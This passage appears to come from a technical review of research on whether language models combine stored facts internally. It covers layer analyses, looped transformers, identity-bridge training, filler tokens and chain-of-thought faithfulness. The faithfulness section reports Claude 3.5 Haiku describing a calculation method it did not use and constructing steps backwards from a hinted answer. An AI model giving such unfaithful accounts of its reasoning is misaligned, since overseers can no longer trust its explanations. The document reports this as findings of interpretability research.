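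| Ann's teacher's neighbour | Practised | Practised | Perfect after long training |
| Fay's teacher's neighbour | Isolated | Practised | Improved later in training |
| Ann's teacher's doctor | Practised | Isolated | Near chance |
| Fay's teacher's doctor | Isolated | Isolated | Near chance |

The model could use an isolated fact for the first hop but not for the second, even when the bridge entity was familiar. Since only 5% of facts were isolated, nearly every bridge entity in the failed questions must have served as a bridge for other facts in training.

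### What happens at layer 5

To find the cause, the researchers first applied the logit lens to the two-hop questions. By layer 5, the hidden state at the first relation ("teacher") strongly favoured the bridge entity. Above layer 5, the final answer became more likely at the second relation ("neighbour").

They then tested whether the model represents Bo the same way however it identified him. They ran a question about Cy's teacher, but replaced the hidden state at "teacher" after layer 5 with the one from a single fact about Ann or Fay. If all three prompts lead to the same representation of Bo, the model should still answer "Dee". Early in training, it usually did not. Replacements from practised facts began to preserve the answer around when the model began to answer questions like the one about Ann. Replacements from isolated facts did so later, around when it began to answer questions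 like the one about Fay. Random noise in the same place lowered accuracy, so the model depended on this hidden state.

The first hop therefore works even for isolated facts, so the problem must be in the second. When a prompt asks directly for Bo's doctor, the lower layers can retrieve Eve, and the upper layers only have to turn this result into an output. On such prompts, Zhang and colleagues found that a single matrix could predict the final hidden state almost perfectly from the state after layer 5. The prediction was clearly worse on two-hop questions, where the lower layers are still identifying Bo. The upper layers then have to get from Bo to Eve, which training on single facts never taught them to do.

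An ordinary transformer apparently has to learn the second fact twice, once in the lower layers for direct questions and once in the upper layers for two-hop questions. Boshi Wang and colleagues had traced the failure to the same cause, which might also explain the contrast in Balesni and colleagues' results. In their test with two invented facts, the second fact was isolated. When the second fact was real, pretraining may already have taught the model to use it as a second hop, for example through texts that mention a language's creator without naming the language. If this is right, models should fail to combine a real first fact with an invented second one, but the only mixed pairs Balesni and colleagues tested had an invented first fact and a real second one.

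Their attempt to store the second facts in higher layers put those facts where the second hop needs them, but the upper layers learned them from prompts that contained the name "Hay". These layers may not recognise Hay when the lower layers have retrieved her from a fact about Russ, so the result is not necessarily evidence against this explanation. Zhang and colleagues avoided this difference by giving the upper layers extra training on the isolated facts. They presented each fact as a pair of hidden states, one for the entity and one for the relation, instead of as words. Accuracy on the two failing types of question rose substantially, although the extra training contained no two-hop examples.

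### Using the same layers twice

A simpler fix is to use the same parameters for both hops. Zhang and colleagues trained a looped transformer, which passes the hidden states through the same four layers twice. A fact about Bo that the model learned for direct questions is then available again in the second pass. Biran and colleagues' back-patching also sends a hidden state through lower layers again, but only in a model that has already been trained.

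The table gives the looped models' accuracy on each type of test question. The last two rows are for models trained on natural-language questions built from Wikidata facts.

| Model and data | Both practised | Only first isolated | Only second isolated | Both isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-type, symbols | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-type, symbols | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-type, text | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
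| Llama-type, text | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

For the loop to work, the lower layers must be able to process the result of the first hop as they would an entity named in a prompt. The researchers tested this by comparing the bridge entity's hidden state after layer 5 in a two-hop question with its state after layer 1 when the prompt named it. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, was about 0 in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the looped one.

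### Teaching the model that Bo is Bo

In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) kept the ordinary architecture and changed the training data. "Bo" is only an output in a fact about Ann and only an input in a fact about Bo's neighbour, so nothing in such data requires the model to treat the two uses of "Bo" as the same person. The researchers therefore added examples, which they call an identity bridge, where the model receives "Bo" and has to output "Bo".

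The researchers trained their models on single facts and identity examples, but no two-hop questions. When each head entity had only one first-hop relation, models of the GPT-2, Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma types answered almost every two-hop question correctly. Accuracy fell steadily as the researchers increased the number of relations to nine.

However, the models may not have worked through the two hops in order. Lin and colleagues found similar behaviour in a much simpler model, which adds up the vectors of the input tokens and multiplies the sum by one matrix:

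f(X) = (E(x₁) + E(x₂) + ... ) W

E(x) is the vector for token x, and W converts the sum into logits. Each token therefore adds a fixed amount to the logit of each possible answer, whatever the other tokens are. With invented numbers, and a second chain in which Gus is the bridge entity and Hal the answer, the question about the neighbour of Ann's teacher might look like this:

| Token | Bo | Gus | Dee | Hal |
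|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| teacher | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| neighbour | −4 | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum | 1 | −2 | 3 | 2 |

"Dee" gets the highest score because "neighbour" raises the score of every neighbour and "Ann" slightly raises Dee's, so the model never has to identify Bo first. But no training example links Ann to Dee, so the 1 in Ann's row needs an explanation.

It comes from the identity examples, which make Bo's own row favour "Bo". The fact about his neighbour makes the same row favour "Dee". Ann's row also has to favour "Bo". Training tends towards solutions in which rows share patterns, so Ann's row takes on part of Bo's pattern, including the preference for "Dee". Without the identity examples, nothing makes Bo's row favour "Bo", so the two rows have no such pattern to share. Lin and colleagues prove for this simple model, with one relation per hop and many entities,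 that it answers two-hop questions correctly when trained with the identity examples and fails without them.

A model can form a shortcut from the head entity to the answer even when researchers have kept every two-hop question out of the training data. Using invented facts ensures that the model hasn't learned this link earlier, but it can still form the link while learning the single facts. This could also explain Balesni and colleagues' success when one of the two facts was real. When Llama learned that Nadia's favourite language is Scala, it may also have strengthened a link from Nadia to Odersky. It would then have combined the two facts during training rather than when it answered the question. To distinguish these cases, a researcher could edit the model after fine-tuning so that it names another creator of Scala. If the answer about Nadia changes too, the model probably looked up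 the creator when it answered.

Lin and colleagues found some evidence of such links in pretrained models. They fine-tuned the models on single facts, then asked questions that left out the first relation, such as "In which city was this novel born?" The probability of the two-hop answer rose most for questions that the model had newly learned to answer. The test is imperfect because a novel is not born anywhere, so the model may take the question to be about the author and still go through two hops.

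Models did better on questions with many relations when they were trained with stronger weight decay, which keeps parameters small, or started with smaller parameters. The hidden state for "Ann's teacher" also moved closer to the one for "Bo", which a model would need to work through the hops in order.

The identity bridge does not explain Balesni and colleagues' failure with two invented facts. Lin and colleagues argue that pretrained models already have something like it, because they can repeat a word when asked. By their account, Llama should have succeeded, because it can presumably repeat "Hay" and each person in Balesni and colleagues' experiment had only one spouse, the easiest case in Lin and colleagues' tests.

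### Training on every word instead of only the answer

Many of these controlled experiments, including Boshi Wang and colleagues', train the model to predict only the answer to each question, whereas real language models learn to predict every token. Zhang and Chen tested whether this difference matters, using two separate sets of 500 entities. The model learned all the single facts in both sets, but its training included two-hop sentences only from the first. The test questions came from the second set, so none of their facts had appeared in a two-hop sentence.

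An ordinary 8-layer transformer and a plain looped model answered at most 1.2% of these questions, whichever way the researchers trained them. Zhang and colleagues' looped models did far better on isolated facts, but those models trained on about seven two-hop examples per practised fact, compared with two in this study.

Zhang and Chen therefore built a family of looped models called Baton. After the first pass, a Baton model converts its prediction of the bridge entity back into the vector for that entity's name, which the second pass can read. This resembles a one-word chain of thought that never appears in the output. The table gives the average test accuracy at its peak and at the end of training.

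| Variant | Answer only: peak | Answer only: end | Every token: peak | Every token: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baton-Q0 | 99% | 99% | 78% | 49% |
| Baton-H | 100% | At least 96% | 0% | 0% |
| Baton-Q | 85% | 29% | 69% | 12% |

Baton-H failed completely when it trained on every token, because one position had two conflicting tasks. After "Ann's teacher's", the model has to identify Bo for the second pass and also predict the next word, "neighbour". When the researchers removed the next-word target at this position, accuracy peaked at 93% and then fell to 6%. Baton-Q0 identifies the bridge entity in a separate stream of hidden states that has no next word to predict, but its accuracy also declined.

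Zhang and Chen located the decline in the second hop. At the end of training, Baton-Q0 still recalled all the single facts. In 17 of 18 runs, it also identified the right bridge entity for at least 86% of the questions. Inserting the correct bridge entity by hand raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points.

They also tried to find out which part of the training signal was responsible. Suppose the training text happens to continue "Ann's teacher's" only with "neighbour", although "doctor" would be equally valid. The model can improve its predictions by memorising this accident. If q is the model's prediction, e the word that actually follows, p_train the frequencies in the training text, and p_ref the prediction that treats all valid relations alike, the error signal is

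q − e = (q − p_ref) + (p_ref − p_train) + (p_train − e)

The second term rewards the model for memorising accidental frequencies, and the third is noise from the particular example. Removing both terms raised peak accuracy from 78% to 93%, but accuracy then fell to 58% by the end of training. This decline disappeared when the researchers also trained the model to predict only the answer in two-hop sentences. It remains unknown why predicting the other words damages the second hop.

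The models had only a few million parameters and trained on a single sentence pattern for 3,000 passes, so the size of the decline may not carry over to large language models. But the experiment suggests that a method that works when a model trains only on answers may not work in ordinary pretraining.

### A two-hop test with the facts in the prompt

Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* tests models after ordinary pretraining. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch, each with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on one to two trillion tokens of web text. The models include transformers and three types of linear model, which compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory instead of attending to every token.

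The prompt gives the birth years of three people with random names, then states that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. The model has to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Picking one of the three years at random is correct 33.3% of the time.

After one trillion tokens, no model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. Most scored within five percentage points of it, although all of them answered at least 99% of questions correctly when the prompt stated the person's birth year. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did better, at about 50%, or 25% after correcting for guessing. Most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text separated the statements.

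The prompt contains all the facts, so this test doesn't measure whether a model can recall two facts from its parameters and combine them. It also isn't evidence of a general limit for transformers, because the large models that Detkov and colleagues tested answered every two-hop question correctly when the prompt supplied the facts, and Llama 3 8B had some success in Balesni and colleagues' version. Meta trained the similar Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 times as many tokens as Allen-Zhu's models, and the Llama versions in Detkov's and Balesni's tests were further trained as assistants.

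The kind of training text may matter more than model size. In earlier experiments, Allen-Zhu found that a transformer with fewer than 100 million parameters quickly learned to follow several links in a prompt when its training data contained such tasks. He therefore recommends including simple two-hop examples early in pretraining, before the model has acquired most of its knowledge.

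## What a model's answers can and cannot show about its internal steps

Two programs can give the same answers to every question in a test and still work in different ways. Suppose one program stores the birth years of 1,000 people and the winners of the Nobel Prize in Literature for 100 years. To find out who won the prize in the year someone was born, it looks up the year and then the winner. Another program stores a direct link from each person to the winner. Both answer all 1,000 questions correctly, so a researcher can't tell them apart by their scores. But if the researcher adds a new person's birth year to each program, only the first can name the winner for that person.

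A researcher who has only a language model's answers can distinguish between possible explanations of how it produced them only by asking questions for which those explanations predict different answers.

### Five explanations of a correct two-hop answer

| Explanation | What it predicts for further questions | Test that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Combination: the model recalls both facts and puts them together | It also answers correctly for other head entities with the same bridge entity, if it knows the single facts | Replace the bridge entity inside the model and see whether the answer changes to match |
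| Stored composite fact: the model learned the link from the head entity to the answer as one fact | It fails on similar questions if it never learned their combined facts | Edit one of the single facts and see whether the two-hop answer stays the same |
| Name association: the head entity's name makes the answer likely | It gives the same answer when the question asks for something else | Keep the head entity and change the relation |
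| Guessing: the wording makes the answer likely | It gives the same answer for other head entities, or for none | Remove the head entity, or use one with a different bridge entity |
| Unseen written reasoning: the model writes steps that the user does not see | It does nearly as well on longer chains and takes longer to respond | Run an open model directly and check every token it generates |

Suppose a model answers "Jaroslav Seifert" when someone asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A researcher could first replace Johansson with Keira Knightley, who was born in 1985, when Claude Simon won. If the model still answers "Seifert", it was probably guessing. The researcher could then keep Johansson but ask about the Nobel Peace Prize, which Desmond Tutu won in 1984. If the model answers "Seifert" again, it has probably just associated the two names.

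If the model passes both tests, the researcher could ask about other people born in 1984, such as LeBron James and Mark Zuckerberg. To answer these questions from composite facts, the model would need a separate link to Seifert for each person. This is unlikely but possible, since one web page about 1984 could list them all. Obscure people make a better test, as long as the model knows their birth years. Even then, the model may have formed the direct links while it learned the single facts, as Lin and colleagues' experiments suggest. Answers alone can't rule this out, so the researcher would have to swap the bridge entity or edit a fact.

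If researchers ask the model to suppose that Johansson was born in 1985 and it answers "Claude Simon", they learn that it can look up a winner when the prompt supplies the year. It may have answered the original question in another way, so this prompt can't replace an edit.

Evidence for one explanation doesn't exclude the others, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's two routes to "Austin" illustrate.

### What a wrong answer leaves open

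Suppose the model instead answers "Claude Simon" to the question about Johansson. If it also gives her birth year as 1985 when asked directly, it has the first fact wrong but may have combined the two facts correctly. This error could be better evidence of combination than the right answer, because hardly any text would connect Johansson with Simon. One case could be a coincidence, so a researcher would have to count how often a model's wrong two-hop answers follow from its wrong answers about the single facts. Latent composability excludes these cases, because it includes only questions for which the model gives both single facts correctly.

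A wrong answer doesn't prove that a fact is missing from the parameters. Calderon and colleagues repeated their questions with written or hidden reasoning switched on. Models trained to reason then recalled 40–65% of the facts that they had failed to recall directly but could supply from a Wikipedia passage, compared with only 5–20% of the facts that they could not supply from the passage. The comparison slightly favors reasoning, because a model counted as having failed if it missed even one of four questions about a fact. In small models, however, the fact often does seem to be missing. By the same test, 85% of the facts were missing from the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

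When a model fails a two-hop question, a researcher can try these changes, roughly in order of how much they help the model:

1. Check that the question has only one answer and that the scoring accepts every form of it.
2. Ask for each single fact separately, in the direction of its hop.
3. Change the format, for example from multiple choice to an open question or an unfinished sentence. With yes-or-no questions, also check for a misplaced threshold.
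4. Add a few worked examples, so that the model does not stop at the bridge entity.
5. Repeat the question or add filler tokens before the answer.
6. Let the model write out its reasoning.

Changing the format is probably more useful than rewording the question, at least with recent models. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing wording close to Wikipedia's with more natural wording, and found no significant effect. But they compared overall distributions, so rewording could still help with some facts and hurt with others.

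The question format also matters. In Elhelo and colleagues' experiment on the training of OLMo-3-7B, the model could sometimes already recognise a fact, for example in multiple choice. The fact was then available on time in a format that required more than judging a statement true or false in only 3–42% of cases, depending on the formats. When the model could already produce the answer itself, the range was 40–90%. A correct choice from a list is therefore weak evidence that the model can recall the fact in a two-hop question.

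A model that fails with reasoning switched on may still do better with a different instruction. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on trivia and other factual questions. It concludes that the models do not, by default, reason as well as they could about stored facts, and that telling them to think step by step helps.

If a model succeeds only when it writes out its reasoning, its failure without written reasoning doesn't mean that it cannot combine the facts at all. It may have recalled both facts and failed at the last step. Brauer and colleagues found signs of this when they had DeepSeek V3 add two recalled numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. They applied the logit lens to the filler tokens between the question and the answer. Both numbers appeared there whether the model's answer was right or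 wrong, but their sum appeared after them only when the answer was right. These results are averages over many questions, so some individual failures may have had other causes.

A model's failure to combine two facts is also weak evidence about whether it can combine others. The transformer that Zhang and colleagues trained on invented facts combined some pairs perfectly and others hardly at all, although it had learned all the individual facts.

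### Facts a model recalls only when it writes

Written reasoning can also help a model answer a question about a single fact, even when there seems to be nothing to work out. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without reasoning first. Each model has the same parameters in both modes, so if it gives the correct answer only when it reasons, the fact was probably already in its parameters, unless the model inferred or guessed it.

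The researchers sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, known as pass@k. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model gives a fact in only 1% of attempts, the chance that it gives the fact at least once in 100 attempts (its pass@100) is about 63%. A model that never gives the right answer in 100 attempts is therefore unlikely to give it in ordinary use.

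Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of 1,000 questions, nearly doubling it in some cases. About 90% of the questions in one set needed only one hop. The improvement was no larger for the complex questions in that set, although there were too few of them to compare precisely.

Researchers often compare a model's answers to two-hop questions with and without a chain of thought. If the model answers correctly only with a chain of thought, writing it out may have helped the model combine the facts or recall one of them. Researchers can distinguish these cases by also testing each fact separately without a chain of thought.

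To find out why reasoning helps, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Ordinary reasoning raised it to 27.9% and 56.9%, so meaningless text produced most of the gain on a single attempt. Writing the sentence only once helped less, which suggests that the extra tokens matter and not just the switch to reasoning mode. Over many attempts, however, no length of meaningless text matched real reasoning.

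The content of the reasoning also helped. The researchers extracted the facts that the model had written, removed statements that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This worked considerably better than adding meaningless text of similar length. For example, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal directly, but it could after reading a list of the first nine. Such a list may help because it resembles the text in which the model learned the fact.

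The filter removed only statements that linked the answer to the question, so the answer's name could still appear elsewhere in the list. When it did, the model may have picked the right name from the list instead of recalling it.

A false fact in a model's written reasoning can also lead to a wrong answer. When all the facts in Gemini's reasoning were correct, the final answer was correct 41.4% of the time on one set and 71.1% on the other. With at least one false fact, these figures fell to 26.4% and 32.2%. Much of the difference could arise because hard questions produce more errors in both the reasoning and the answer, so the researchers also compared correct and faulty reasoning within each question. They report regression slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no effect. But random error in the success rates also pushes such a slope below 1, and some of those rates came from as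 few as ten samples. A better test would be to insert a false fact and check whether the answer changes.

### How much a model can do without writing

In a June 2026 study, Ward and colleagues measured models' time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time without written reasoning. The best model's horizon was just over three minutes. The confidence interval for the horizon's doubling time is wide, corresponding to growth by a factor of between 1.4 and 4.5 a year.

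A longer horizon may mean that a model can perform more steps internally, recalls facts more reliably, or has memorised more solutions. A model that has memorised the solution to a well-known puzzle can pass the task without working anything out, even if the puzzle takes a person several minutes.

Ward and colleagues found that filler tokens mostly had a negligible effect, whereas Greenblatt found that they raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on two-hop questions by 14 percentage points. The difference in tasks could explain much of this gap. Greenblatt's questions all required the model to chain facts, while Ward and colleagues' 43 sets of tasks also included programming and simple recall. If filler raised accuracy by 14 points on three of those sets and had no effect on the rest, the average over all sets would rise by only about one point.

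Filler can also help on some questions and hurt on others. Brauer and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 to add two recalled numbers and found that a counting sequence used as filler changed about 9% of its answers from wrong to right. The net improvement was much smaller, so many other answers must have changed from right to wrong.

The choice of model matters too, as the contrast between DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 3 showed. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler on common benchmarks, but notes that larger models might. Brauer and colleagues may also have made filler more effective by putting it after the question and including it in the worked examples. To find out which differences matter, researchers would have to run both sets of questions on the same models with the same filler.

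Filler tokens can carry information even when their average effect is negligible. Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" that differed only in the fact to recall. They copied the internal values at 100 filler dots from one question into the model's run on the other. The first question's answer then rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. Although a reader would see only punctuation, the dots evidently carried information about the recalled fact.

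### Whether the written steps match the computation

A model can also write a convincing account of a method it did not use. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimates that the sum is near 92, another works out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, suggests that this is because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing it internally.

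This explanation came after the answer, so the answer could not have depended on it. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model can use it as it continues, but the written steps may not match the model's internal ones. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the square root of 64, which matched its written steps. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no trace of that calculation. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

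The missing calculation is weaker evidence than the mismatch in the addition example. The researchers say their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so they could have missed a calculation that took place.

Similar internal activity is not enough to show that written reasoning matches the way a model answers directly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared direct answers with answers after a chain of thought in five models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then removed the features that were active in both runs from the direct run and measured the effect:

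Δp = P(answer) − P(answer without the shared features)

Removing shared features lowered the answer's probability far more than removing the same number of random ones. But the amount of overlap hardly predicted the size of the effect. Of the cases with above-median overlap, 54% also had an above-median effect, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of the important features represented concepts that did not appear in the written reasoning.

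Even a large Δp may reveal little about the model's internal steps. Wang and colleagues used only cases where both runs gave the same answer, and they examined the hidden state at the position of that answer. The shared features could therefore mostly represent the answer itself, which would be the same even if the two runs computed it differently.

Changing a written step is a more direct test of whether the answer depends on it. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave two small Qwen3 models prompts with invented facts and questions of two to six hops. The models had to write the entity they reached at each step. For every step, the researchers chose a different entity that would lead to a known new answer. They introduced it in one test by editing the written text, and in another by leaving the text unchanged and patching the hidden states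 at the written entity after one layer.

In the 4-billion-parameter model, editing the text produced the predicted new answer in 88.2% of cases, and patching did so in 76.9%. Patching at a random position did so in only 11.3%, so the written steps clearly affected the answer. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the success rate of patching fell from 68.4% for two-hop questions to 29.7% for six-hop questions. The smaller model apparently relied less on each written step as the chain grew longer.

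Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the written steps, but patching may understate it. When they patched a fact in the prompt itself, which they treat as the upper limit for patching, the answer changed as predicted in only 83% of cases. Text editing exceeded that rate. A patch after one layer leaves the original entity in the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it, whereas editing the text changes the entity in every layer. Since a model normally continues from the text it has written, text editing may be the more natural test.

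Neither test shows how the same model would answer without writing intermediate steps first. If it has already written "1984", it only needs to recall who won the Nobel Prize that year. To answer directly, it would also have to work out the year internally, in a form that later layers can use.
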